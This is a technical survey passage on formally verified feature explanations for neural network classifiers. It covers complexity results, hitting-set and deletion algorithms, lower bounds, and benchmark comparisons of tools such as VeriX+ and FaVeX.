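At (1, 1, 1), m is 9. Lowering only x3 to 0 reduces m to 8, while lowering only x1 or only x2 to 0 reduces it to 5. Feature 3 therefore looks least important, so the sensitivity and margin orders both test it first. The procedure frees it and then has to keep features 1 and 2, because (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both give m = −1. The result, {1, 2}, is subset-minimal but twice as large as necessary, because {3} is also sufficient. When x3 = 1, the ReLU is always 0 and m is at least 1.

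Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order is circular because it requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method, FAME, still ranks features by estimated importance, but it updates the ranking as it frees them. It bounds each feature's worst effect on the margin, frees a group of features whose combined effect is provably harmless, and recalculates the bounds before choosing the next group.

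The FAME paper compares VeriX+ alone with FAME followed by a VeriX+ run that removes any remaining superfluous features. Adding FAME reduced the average explanation from 280 to 224 pixels on a fully connected MNIST network, from 160 to 114 on a convolutional MNIST network, and from 338 to 322 on a convolutional GTSRB network. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network the average rose from 313 to 333. No order or ranking method tested so far is best on every network, so it is worth trying more than one and keeping the shortest explanation if time permits the extra queries.

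## Finding a smallest explanation, or bounding its size

A good traversal order makes a small explanation likely, but the deletion procedure cannot show how close its result is to the smallest one. Suppose it finds four pixels that guarantee the class of an MNIST image. Proving that no smaller set is sufficient requires showing that each of the roughly 80 million sets of three pixels is insufficient. Sets of one or two pixels need no separate check, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when pixels are added.

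### Why "smallest" is harder than "minimal"

Subset-minimality concerns one set and the sets made by removing a single feature from it. Being smallest is a claim about every set of features, including those that have nothing in common with the explanation already found. Written out, the question is whether:

there is a set S with |S| ≤ k such that, for every completion x of S, κ(x) = c.

The class NP contains questions of the form "is there a …?" for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Finding a counterexample is one such problem, since checking one takes a single run of the network. For a small explanation, the proposed answer is a set S, and checking it means ruling out a counterexample among all its completions, which is as hard as verification. Questions like this, of the form "is there a … such that for every …?", make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. An NP procedure could answer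 them if it could also call a solver that instantly solved any NP problem. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems much harder than those in NP.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks with several layers. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees and solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold.

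The proof for networks starts from a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem about logical formulas. Given a combination of conditions that makes a formula true, the problem is to decide whether some k or fewer of those conditions are enough to make it true. A network that computes the formula turns this into a question about explanations, but an explanation could also keep features outside the given combination. The proof therefore requires k + 1 versions of the formula to hold at once, each with its own copies of the outside features. Keeping outside features then doesn't help, because an explanation with only k features leaves at least one version with none of its outside features kept.

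That proof covers networks whose inputs are 0 or 1. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues extend the result to continuous inputs. A counterexample made of real numbers might take too many digits to write down, so they guess which linear case applies to each ReLU and then use linear programming to find the input. They also show that the problem is only NP-complete if the free features take one fixed set of values, such as zero for every removed pixel, rather than every possible value. Sahoo and colleagues gave this version to Z3, which still failed on most of their images.

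Approximating the smallest explanation is also hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee an explanation within a factor of n^(1/2 − δ) of the smallest size, for n features and any δ above 0. For 784 pixels, the square root of n is 28, so as a rough guide, it is hard to guarantee even an explanation within about 28 times the smallest size. These are worst-case results, and a particular network and input may be much easier.

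### Building the explanation from counterexamples

The usual exact method relies on the hitting-set duality, by which a smallest explanation is a smallest set with at least one feature from every contrastive set. Listing all the contrastive sets could take exponential time, so Ignatiev and colleagues collect them only as they are needed:

1. Start with an empty collection of contrastive sets.
2. Find a smallest set of features that hits everything in the collection. This is the candidate.
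3. Ask the verifier whether the candidate is sufficient. If the answer is UNSAT, the candidate is a smallest explanation.
4. If the answer is SAT, add the set of features in which the counterexample differs from the actual input, and return to step 2.

On the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), with free features ranging over their whole domains, one possible run is:

| Candidate | Verifier's answer | Contrastive set added |
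|---|---|---|
| {} | SAT: (0, 0, 0), m = −0.4 | {1, 2, 3} |
| {1} | SAT: (1, 0, 0), m = −0.65 | {2, 3} |
| {2} | SAT: (0, 1, 0), m = −0.4 | {1, 3} |
| {3} | UNSAT: lowest m is 0.6 | |

After the third counterexample, {3} is the only single feature that hits all three sets, and the verifier proves it sufficient.

The result is a smallest explanation because every sufficient set must hit all the collected contrastive sets, and no smaller set does. The procedure also terminates because no candidate can repeat. Each counterexample agrees with the candidate's kept features, so the new contrastive set contains none of them, and the candidate fails to hit it.

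The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. The first one above changes all three features and rules out only the empty set. If the verifier had returned (1, 0, 0) first, the contrastive set {2, 3} would have ruled out {1} as well and saved a query. A program can often shrink a contrastive set without the verifier by restoring features to their actual values and running the network. Restoring x1 in (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), for which the network still outputs "no", so {1, 2, 3} shrinks to {2, 3}.

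The deletion procedure can be stopped at any point and still give a sufficient set, though perhaps a large one. The hitting-set method produces no explanation until its last query, but stopping it early still gives a lower bound, since the smallest explanation cannot have fewer features than the current candidate.

The same kind of duality can be applied to parts of a network as well as to input features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it to look for the smallest circuits, which are parts of a network that preserve its behaviour on a task.

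### What the extra search buys

Ignatiev and colleagues ran both methods on their twelve tabular datasets. The search for smallest explanations covered every sample within the limit of 1,800 seconds on nine of them, using the MILP solver:

| Dataset (features) | Average size, subset-minimal | Average size, smallest | Average time, subset-minimal (s) | Average time, smallest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
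| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

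On hepatitis, searching for a smallest explanation removed two features on average and took about 48 times as long as finding a subset-minimal one. The trade-off was best on the voting data, where explanations were 24 per cent smaller and took about twice as long to find. Across these nine datasets, subset-minimal explanations contain 58.2 per cent of the features on average, and smallest ones contain 52.6 per cent. Ignatiev and colleagues could not find a smallest explanation for any MNIST image within an hour. They call the overall advantage of smallest explanations "questionable".

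That judgement fits their data, but later experiments with additive models found much larger gaps between the two kinds of explanation. They also confirmed how quickly exact search becomes impractical. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* tests the hitting-set method, and a brute-force search through sets of increasing size, on small networks for tabular data with a radius of 0.1:

| Dataset (features) | Inputs solved by brute force | Inputs solved by hitting sets |
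|---|---|---|
| California Housing (8) | 4,128 of 4,128 | 4,128 of 4,128 |
| Diabetes (8) | 154 of 154 | 72 of 154 |
| Heart Disease (13) | 14 of 61 | 8 of 61 |
| German Credit (20) | 0 of 200 | 23 of 200 |

With eight features there are only 256 possible sets, and most of the smallest explanations contained one feature or none, so brute force finished early. Its median time on the housing data was 6.5 seconds, compared with 325 seconds for the hitting-set method. The hitting-set method solved more inputs only on German Credit, which has over a million possible sets. Both methods should return explanations of the same size for every input, but their averages on the housing data are 1.26 and 1.17 features. At least one method must have returned explanations of the wrong size for some inputs, perhaps because the verifier left some queries undecided.

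### A lower bound from single features and pairs

Finding the smallest explanation can take too long, so Bassan and Katz bound its size by running two searches in parallel. The deletion procedure's current set gives an upper bound, and a search for small contrastive sets gives a lower bound. If the current set has seven features and the lower bound is five, the current set is at most 7/5 = 1.4 times the smallest size.

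The second search first frees each feature on its own. Any feature that can flip the class alone belongs to every explanation, so each one adds 1 to the bound. It then frees the remaining features two at a time. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each pair that can flip the class. The fewest features that satisfy this requirement form a minimum vertex cover, a standard problem in graph theory: treat features as points and pairs as lines, and choose the fewest points that touch every line. The bound is:

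number of single features that flip the class + size of the minimum vertex cover of the pairs.

In the three-feature network, no single feature flips the answer, but the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) do. Feature 3 is in both pairs, so the lower bound on the size of an explanation is 1. If the deletion procedure returned {1, 2}, the user would know that this explanation is at most twice the smallest size, and here it is exactly twice.

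These queries are relatively quick to solve because at most two features are free, but an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Extending the search to triples would add the 80 million sets mentioned at the start of this section.

Bassan and Katz tested the method on two networks with 40 hidden nodes each, using MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing. After an hour, the average ratio was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST (1.23 in a table in their appendix). Only 16 per cent of the MNIST runs had finished by then, so more time would probably have lowered the MNIST ratio. These figures are consistent with the worst-case theorem about approximation, because the method calculates a ratio for each input rather than guaranteeing one in advance.

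The choice of images probably helped, since Bassan and Katz took the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident. Close to the boundary between two classes, changing one or two pixels is more likely to flip the answer, which raises the lower bound. When the network is confident, or a small radius restricts the free pixels, there may be no contrastive sets of one or two pixels. In the three-feature network at a radius of 0.7, the answer flips only if all three features change together, so checking single features and pairs gives a lower bound of 0. A failed proof for the empty set would raise the bound only to 1.

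A second caution is that the published ratios are guarantees only if Bassan and Katz halved the size of the vertex cover. Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, so they used a fast greedy algorithm that picks an uncovered pair, adds both its features and repeats. The resulting cover can be twice the minimum size, so only half its size is a valid lower bound. In the three-feature network, the algorithm could pick (1, 3) and stop with a cover of two features, although the smallest explanation has one.

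The same authors use the contrastive sets to speed up the deletion procedure, and they also compute bounds for bundles of pixels.

### Additive models make the smallest set reachable

The hardness results concern networks in general, and some restricted designs escape them. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

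Here β is a constant, and the model outputs "yes" if the score is at least 0. For an input classified "yes", let Δᵢ be the largest drop in the score that changing feature i alone can cause. Since no feature affects another's term, the worst completion sets every free feature to its own worst value. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of the free features add up to no more than the original score.

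We can now find a smallest explanation by freeing features in order of increasing drop and stopping before the total drop exceeds the score. This follows from an exchange argument. If an explanation keeps feature i but frees feature j, and j has the larger drop, then swapping them lowers the total drop and leaves the size unchanged. Repeating such swaps turns any smallest explanation into one that keeps only the features with the largest drops.

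Suppose an additive model has a score of 2.6, and changing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 1, 1.25 and 2 respectively. The three-feature network has the same values when one feature changes at a time. In the additive model, freeing features 1 and 2 can lower the score by at most 2.25, which is less than 2.6, so the decision holds. Freeing feature 3 as well could lower it by 4.25, which is enough to change the decision. The user can therefore verify by addition alone that {3} is a smallest explanation.

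The drops are usually too hard to calculate exactly, because each fᵢ is still a neural network. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to enclose each drop in an interval, and halve the intervals until they no longer overlap and the features can be sorted. Even when two drops are almost equal, the number of steps grows only linearly with the size of the model's description. Each query involves a small network with one input, and queries for different features can run in parallel. A binary search over the sorted list then finds how many features can be freed, using a number of queries on the full model that grows with the logarithm of n.

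They compared this method with the deletion procedure, using both the features' original order and a sensitivity order:

| Dataset | Smallest: size / time (s) | Deletion, original order: size / time (s) | Deletion, sensitivity order: size / time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 / 36 | 16.58 / 635 | 16.27 / 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 / 133 | 12.42 / 474 | 3.82 / 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 / 318 | 15.60 / 146 | 9.45 / 250 |

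On Breast Cancer, the smallest explanations had about a quarter as many features as the subset-minimal ones and took far less time to find. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order gave explanations that were nearly as small, so a good order can be enough, but a user couldn't tell from the output that it had been. On FICO HELOC, a credit dataset, the new method was the slowest of the three.

The verifier is still needed even though each fᵢ is a simple curve that one could plot. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier queries with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31 per cent of the explanations on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC were sufficient.

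### When features interact

The budget argument fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier network that showed the weakness of single-feature scores, lowering x1 alone to 0 reduces the output by 4, and lowering x3 alone reduces it by 1. Making both changes would reduce an additive model's output by 5, but it reduces this network's output by 10, and the decision becomes "no". How much freeing feature 3 can reduce the output depends on which other features are free, so no single ranking gives the right order.

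*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies additive models whose components can each depend on several features. Its main theorem states that finding a smallest explanation is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if no component depends on more than some fixed number of features. The published proof has a gap because it starts from formulas in which every term is short and one term contains every variable. Such formulas have only a few variables, so brute force solves them easily.

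A different construction does prove the theorem. It adds helper inputs that record each intermediate result of a logical circuit, and components that penalise any wrongly recorded step, so a counterexample must record a correct run that ends in "no". Each step involves only a few inputs, but together the steps can carry out any computation. The construction includes more copies of the helper inputs than the explanation may have features, each copy with its own on-off switch, so that an explanation can't just keep the helper inputs.

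The paper also identifies a manageable case, in which interactions are sparse and the features fall into small groups that do not affect one another. The drops then add up across groups but not within them. A verifier bounds the drop for every choice of free features within a group, and a MILP solver picks the combination that frees the most features overall. A group of four features requires 15 such bounds.

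On nine tabular datasets, this method gave smaller explanations on average than deletion with either order. On German Credit, they contained 31 per cent of the features, against 55 per cent for the better order. But the running time rises steeply with the size of the groups. On data about bicycle rentals, the average time per explanation was 243 seconds for a model whose components use up to two features, 914 seconds for up to three and 3,501 seconds for up to four. The models' accuracies were 91.6, 91.8 and 93.0 per cent, respectively. With up to four features per component, only 32 per cent of the inputs had a usable explanation within the one-hour limit.

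For denser interactions, the paper proposes a stricter condition called strong sufficiency, under which the same free feature can take different values in different components. Suppose two components share the free feature x2. They contribute −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the real score is always 1. Under strong sufficiency, both can contribute −2, so the set fails with a score of −4. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. Because the drops add up again, a smallest strongly sufficient set is much easier to find, but it need not be a smallest explanation. On five of the nine datasets, at least one of the deletion orders gave smaller sets on average.

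For one patient whom a model classified as free of heart disease, the method returned five features, including the type of chest pain, while deletion with a sensitivity order returned eight. The calculation rules out only strongly sufficient sets of four or fewer features. An ordinary explanation of that size could still exist, although the paper concludes that none does.

An organisation that already uses a standard network could detect the network's most important interactions and train a sparse additive model on them. In the paper's tests on two medical datasets, this produced groups of at most four features. Accuracy fell from 75.3 to 72.7 per cent on Diabetes and from 86.9 to 83.6 per cent on Heart Disease. The method then found a smallest explanation for every test input. However, the proofs apply only to the new model, so the organisation would have to use that model for its decisions.

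## Using fewer and cheaper verifier calls

The deletion procedure tests every feature once, so an MNIST image needs 784 tests, and the tests get slower as more features become free. A tool can save time by running fewer tests or making each one easier, and the fastest tools do both. In this section, a call is one test of a candidate set, which may involve several solver runs because VeriX+ checks each rival class separately.

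### Testing features in batches

If the class stays the same with a group of features free, it also stays the same with any part of that group free. One UNSAT answer can therefore free many features at once. VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues, splits the ordered list of features in half and tries to free the first half in one call. If the answer is UNSAT, that half stays free and VeriX+ tries the second half. If the answer is SAT, it splits the first half again, down to single features if necessary, and then works through the second half in the same way.

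This binary search gives the same explanation as testing the features one by one in the same order. The one-by-one procedure would also have freed every feature in a batch that passes, and when a batch fails, the tool splits it before deciding which of its features to free.

In the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), with the order 1, 2, 3 and the batches {1, 2} and {3}, freeing features 1 and 2 together gives UNSAT. Freeing feature 3 as well gives SAT, so finding the explanation {3} takes two calls instead of three. With the order 3, 1, 2, freeing the first batch {3, 1} gives SAT. The tool then needs three more calls to free feature 3 and keep the other two, for a total of four, compared with three for the one-by-one procedure.

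Unlike the other methods, when QuickXplain can't free the first half of a batch, it tries to free the second half while the first half stays fixed. Features late in the order can therefore become free before earlier ones, which changes the explanation. With the order 3, 1, 2, freeing {3, 1} fails, freeing {2} succeeds, freeing {2, 3} fails, freeing {2, 1} succeeds and freeing everything fails. After these five calls, QuickXplain returns the explanation {3}, whereas the other methods return {1, 2}.

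### Searching for one kept feature at a time

Izza and colleagues use a dichotomic search to find the kept features one by one. It fixes the features at the start of the list, frees the rest, and uses binary search to find the shortest starting section that is still sufficient. The last feature in that section is necessary, because the section would be insufficient without it. The search keeps this feature, frees everything after it, and repeats on the features before it.

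Dichotomic search needs about log₂ n verifier calls for each feature it keeps, where n is the number of features. With 1,024 pixels that is about ten calls per kept pixel, so the method needs fewer calls than one-by-one deletion only if the explanation has fewer than roughly 100 pixels. Izza and colleagues note that explanations can contain 65 to 75 per cent of the features, in which case dichotomic search is unlikely to need fewer calls. Bassan and Katz also run repeated binary searches, assuming that a good traversal order puts nearly all the removable features first.

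Dichotomic search's main advantage is that it can run in parallel. SwiftXplain, the tool by Izza and colleagues, tests many starting sections of different lengths at the same time. With 60 processors and 1,024 pixels, one round of calls narrows the position of the next kept feature to a range of about 17 pixels, and a second round finds it. The tool stops the remaining jobs as soon as the answers locate the right section. This takes more total computation, but the user waits for two rounds instead of ten sequential calls.

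Near the end of a run, most of the undecided features are probably necessary, and SwiftXplain can switch to a different parallel test. It takes up to 60 undecided features and, in a separate call for each, frees that feature along with those already free. If every call finds a counterexample, all the tested features are necessary and the tool keeps them after a single round. If some calls return UNSAT, it frees only one of the features tested in those calls, since freeing two together may allow the class to change even if freeing either alone does not. The published procedure then discards the counterexamples from that round. It could safely use them to keep the corresponding features, because a counterexample remains valid when more features become free.

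### Counting the calls

The table shows how many calls each method makes for eight features. Wu and colleagues' formulas give the first and last figures for the two VeriX+ methods, and the other entries come from tracing the published procedures by hand.

| Method | No feature kept | Only the last feature kept | All eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Binary search (VeriX+) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
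| QuickXplain (VeriX+) | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Dichotomic search | 4 | 6 | 16 |

For binary search, the worst-case number of calls K satisfies K(2n) = 2·K(n) + 1, with K(2) = 2. This gives 5 calls for four features and 11 for eight. The eight-feature worst case occurs even when only the first and fifth features are kept, because every large batch then fails. The published procedure also repeats calls. When only the last of eight features is necessary, three of its six calls try to free all eight. Caching failed sets would reduce the total to four calls.

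Wu and colleagues say QuickXplain makes ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 calls in the best case and 2·(n − 1) in the worst, when every feature is kept. The worst-case figure is too low. For three features it is four calls, but the run above took five. The fifth call was unnecessary, since freeing {3, 1} had already failed and freeing more features could not help. With eight features, if changing feature 1, 3, 5 or 7 alone can flip the class and the others are irrelevant, the published procedure makes 18 calls, though the formula gives a maximum of 14.

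Dichotomic search frees features from the end of its list, so it works best when the important features are at the start. If the only necessary feature comes first instead of last, the search makes four calls instead of six.

Wu and colleagues also counted calls on image classifiers, comparing VeriX+ with the dichotomic search:

| Network (pixels) | VeriX+: calls | VeriX+: size | Dichotomic: calls | Dichotomic: size |
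|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (784) | 437 | 167.8 | 1,203 | 175.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional (784) | 211 | 82.4 | 557 | 85.7 |
| GTSRB, fully connected (1,024) | 511 | 251.6 | 3,826 | 464.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional (1,024) | 559 | 275.1 | 4,040 | 479.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (1,024) | 765 | 378.9 | 3,912 | 464.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (1,024) | 985 | 488.6 | 5,219 | 609.3 |

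The comparison changes both the search algorithm and the pixel order. VeriX+ ran QuickXplain rather than binary search and used its bound-propagation order, while the dichotomic search used the older sensitivity order. The bound-propagation order explains part of the gap on GTSRB, where it nearly halved the size of the explanations. It can't explain most of the gap, because VeriX+ made 2.0 to 2.6 calls per kept pixel and the dichotomic search made 6.5 to 8.6. On five of the six networks, the dichotomic search made more calls than there are pixels. The exception was the network with the smallest explanations, which fits the estimate of about log₂ n calls per kept feature. These results don't count against the parallel version, where the number of rounds matters more than the number of calls.

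A fairer test ran VeriX+ and Huang and Marques-Silva's version of QuickXplain with the same feature order. Their explanations were the same size, but VeriX+ made 24 to 33 per cent fewer verifier calls because it skips some single-feature tests whose answers it already has.

Making fewer calls also took less time. The next table gives the average seconds per explanation for the images from the earlier comparison of traversal orders, at a radius of 5 per cent for MNIST and 1 per cent for the other datasets.

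| Network | One by one, sensitivity order | Binary search, sensitivity order | Binary search, bound-propagation order | QuickXplain, bound-propagation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 92.3 | 29.6 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 439.2 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 47.4 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 614.9 | 233.8 | 149.7 | 196.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,897.6 | 394.0 | 251.0 | 330.1 |
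| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 438.0 | 292.2 | 238.8 | 316.9 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,617.0 | 448.2 | 371.1 | 482.2 |

On the convolutional MNIST network, the time fell from 439.2 to 42.0 seconds. Checking the most likely rival classes first saved about 40 seconds, binary search saved about 353, and the new order saved the remaining four. The order mattered more on the GTSRB networks because it made the explanations much smaller. With that order, QuickXplain was 13 to 33 per cent slower than binary search, and its explanations were barely smaller.

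### Skipping tests with known answers

Bassan and Katz avoid some verifier calls by reusing the contrastive single features and pairs found in their search for a lower bound. The deletion procedure keeps every contrastive single feature without testing it. Once it frees one feature in a contrastive pair, it keeps the other without a test, because freeing both would allow the prediction to change.

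In the three-feature network, where the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 3), a procedure that starts by freeing feature 3 can then keep features 1 and 2 and finish after one call. Finding the pairs also takes verifier calls, so the method is mainly useful to someone who wants the lower bound anyway.

### Finding counterexamples cheaply

Each feature kept in a subset-minimal explanation needs a counterexample. A full search for one covers all values of all the free features, but a much smaller search is often enough. In the three-feature network with the order 3, 1, 2, the procedure first frees feature 3, and the lowest score is then m = 0.6, at (1, 1, 0). To test feature 1, the procedure can hold x3 at 0 and vary only x1. At x1 = 0 the input is (0, 1, 0), the score is −0.4 and the answer is "no", so feature 1 is necessary. Holding x3 at 0 and lowering only x2 gives (1, 0, 0), which shows that feature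 2 is also necessary.

Bassan and Katz call their version local-singleton search. When a test produces a counterexample, they fix the free features at their values in that counterexample and use the verifier to check whether changing any one of the remaining features would change the predicted class. These queries are fast because each varies only one feature. The method relies on misclassified inputs lying close together, which would make values that change the class in one test likely to change it in the next.

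The algorithm must first reset the feature under test to its actual value, which the published pseudocode does not state. If the feature kept its value from the counterexample, the input would still have the wrong class and every remaining feature would look necessary. The explanation would then be sufficient but probably far too large.

Bassan and Katz compared their full method with one-by-one deletion on 100 MNIST images, using the network with 40 hidden nodes and letting free pixels take any value. Both methods used Marabou and the same initial ranking of the pixels. Within the one-hour limit, the full method settled 40.4 per cent more pixels on average and timed out on 10 per cent fewer images. Its explanations at the time limit were 9.7 per cent smaller, mainly because a pixel counts as part of the explanation until the procedure has freed it. Bassan and Katz also switched off one component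 at a time, and found that local-singleton search contributed most to the number of pixels settled and binary search most to shrinking the explanation.

FaVeX, the tool by De Palma and colleagues, uses an adversarial attack instead of a verifier for the same purpose. An attack follows the network's gradients towards a different class, so it can find counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. FaVeX first runs an ordinary attack over all the free features. If that fails, it takes the point from the previous search that came closest to a different class, fixes the earlier free features at their values there, and varies only the newly freed feature. It runs 128 of these attacks in parallel, including one from each end of the feature's range. If they all fail, FaVeX runs the full branch-and-bound search.

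These shortcuts can't make an insufficient set look sufficient, because they only search for counterexamples. Running the network on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is genuine. If a shortcut finds none, the tool still needs an UNSAT answer before it frees another feature, and that answer must cover the full ranges of that feature and all those already free.

### Reusing earlier case splits

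Removing a feature requires a proof, and FaVeX speeds up some of these proofs by reusing the ReLU splits from the previous branch-and-bound search. The final cases of that search, called leaves, show which splits were useful. The next query usually has only one more free feature, so the same splits may help again, and FaVeX starts from the old leaves instead of the undivided query.

De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset. With six features free, the verifier splits on one ReLU and then splits one of the two resulting cases on another, which gives three cases. When a seventh feature becomes free, the search starts from these three cases.

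This is safe because FaVeX reuses only the division into cases. A ReLU's input is either negative or not, whatever values the features take, so the old leaves still cover every possible input. The bounds calculated inside each leaf may no longer hold when another feature can vary, so the verifier recalculates them. If it reused the old bounds, it could certify a set that is not sufficient.

FaVeX limits the number of stored leaves because too many can slow the search down. On the GTSRB network with two hidden layers of 50 nodes, each explanation took an average of 41 seconds with a limit of 25, 29 seconds with a limit of 500, and 30 seconds with no limit. On a larger convolutional MNIST network, removing the limit raised the average from 613 to 786 seconds.

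### Why binary search wins in one paper and loses in another

De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of each FaVeX component separately, using the same verifier and traversal order. Times are average seconds per explanation. "Kept" is the share of pixels in the explanation. Starting with "+ leaves", each column adds one component to the setup in the previous column.

| Network, dataset and radius | Kept | One by one | Binary search | + leaves | + restricted attack | FaVeX |
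|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 10, MNIST, 0.1 | 9% | 183 | 65 | not used | 26 | 21 |
| Width 10, GTSRB, 0.05 | 34% | 518 | 345 | not used | 56 | 26 |
| Width 50, MNIST, 0.2 | 11% | 243 | 146 | not used | 58 | 48 |
| Width 50, GTSRB, 0.1 | 28% | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
| Width 50, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20% | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |
| 3-layer convolutional, MNIST, 0.25 | 32% | 1,165 | 1,027 | 1,041 | 728 | 613 |
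| 3-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45% | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,374 | 1,334 | 1,151 |
| 7-layer convolutional, MNIST, 0.25 | 58% | 7,980 | 9,165 | 9,116 | 5,407 | 4,447 |
| 7-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 72% | 6,869 | 8,284 | 8,231 | 8,305 | 6,533 |

The first five rows are averages over 100 images, the 3-layer rows are averages over ten, and the 7-layer rows are averages over three. The convolutional rows also use a modified definition of an explanation that allows for verifier timeouts, so times are comparable only within a row.

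On the GTSRB network of width 50, FaVeX took 30 seconds, compared with 477 for binary search and 688 for one-by-one deletion. The restricted attack gave the largest gain, cutting the time to a fifth. Leaf reuse helped on the two small networks where FaVeX used it, but made almost no difference on the convolutional ones. De Palma and colleagues suggest that because the convolutional networks have so many ReLUs, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

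Binary search was faster than one-by-one deletion in the first six rows and slower in the last three. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explanations. When an explanation contains a large share of the pixels, most batches include a necessary pixel and fail, so the search has to test many features individually in addition to the failed batches. The table is consistent with this explanation, since binary search loses its advantage somewhere between 32 and 45 per cent of the pixels kept.

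But size alone does not explain why binary search did so well in VeriX+. On the convolutional GTSRB network with the sensitivity order, the explanations contained 56 per cent of the pixels, and binary search was still more than three times as fast. One likely reason is that failed calls in VeriX+ usually need fewer queries than successful ones. With ten classes, VeriX+ needs nine UNSAT results to free anything, but a single SAT result ends a failed call, often at the first rival. Binary search saves time by replacing many successful calls with a few successful and several failed ones. FaVeX compares the predicted class with all its rivals at once, so a successful call does not need a separate query for each rival. A failed batch can also be slow on FaVeX's larger networks, where many searches end without either a proof or a counterexample.

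FaVeX limits the time lost to failed batches by giving a batch only a tenth of the time allowed for a single feature, and by switching permanently to one-by-one tests once a test of a single feature fails. The switch is based on the assumption that a good order puts most removable features first, so few large removable batches should remain after that failure. Switching saved time in every row, and it is the only component that did so in all the convolutional rows.

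### Which method to use

For a tabular model with ten or twenty features, one-by-one deletion is usually enough, because batches can save only a few calls. For images, it helps to explain a few typical inputs first and see how many pixels remain. If the explanations contain less than about a third of the pixels, binary search is a good choice. If they contain more, FaVeX's combination of batches and one-by-one tests is safer, though a tool that checks rivals separately may still gain from batches alone.

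QuickXplain is most useful when no good traversal order is available, since it can partly correct a bad one. On the convolutional GTSRB network with the sensitivity order, it saved 63 pixels but took 18 per cent longer than binary search. SwiftXplain suits users with many processors and verifier calls slow enough to justify the extra work.

A restricted attack is worth adding to any of these methods because it adds little time when it fails. The worst result in the table above was a slowdown of about 1 per cent. Leaf reuse is worth trying on small networks whose proofs require splitting, with a limit on the number of stored leaves.

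## What to report when the verifier cannot decide

The deletion procedure needs a definite answer to every query, but on large networks the verifier often times out or, if it is incomplete, returns "unknown". In either case, the usual response is to keep the feature being tested.

### The cost of keeping undecided features

The final set is then still sufficient, but it may no longer be subset-minimal, because an "unknown" provides no counterexample for the kept feature.

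Take the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1) with a radius of 0.63, so each free feature ranges from 0.37 to 1. Suppose the verifier uses only interval arithmetic and tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3:

| Feature tested | Free during the test | Interval bound on m | True lowest m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | 1.97 | 1.97 | free |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1.1825 | 1.34 | free |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | −0.0775 | 0.08 | unknown, so keep |

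In the last test, h1 is at least 0.48 and h2 is at most 0.63, which gives a lower bound of 0.48 − 0.25·0.63 − 0.4 = −0.0775. These extremes never occur together, because h1 is 0.48 only when x1 = x2 = 0.37, and then h2 is 0. The true minimum is 0.08, so the empty set is sufficient, but the procedure returns {3}. A complete verifier could prove that the empty set is sufficient by splitting the second ReLU once.

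The last query is the same in every order, because by then all three features are free. The order 3, 1, 2 therefore returns {2}, and 2, 3, 1 returns {1}. The kept feature is the one tested last, so a reader who took it for the one the network relies on would be misled.

In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues measured this cost by computing explanations with Marabou's complete search and again with DeepPoly, which only propagates linear bounds through the network:

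| Dataset and radius | Complete: pixels | Complete: time (s) | Incomplete: pixels | Incomplete: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 180.6 | 174.8 | 330.8 | 106.1 |
| GTSRB, 0.5% | 357.0 | 853.9 | 385.2 | 858.4 |

With incomplete checks, the MNIST explanations grew by 83 per cent, although the network has only 20 ReLUs. They were larger than those from complete search with a random pixel order. On GTSRB, the incomplete checks saved no time and made the explanations 8 per cent larger. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the radius. At the 0.5 per cent used for GTSRB, the bounds alone settle most queries, which leaves few for a complete search.

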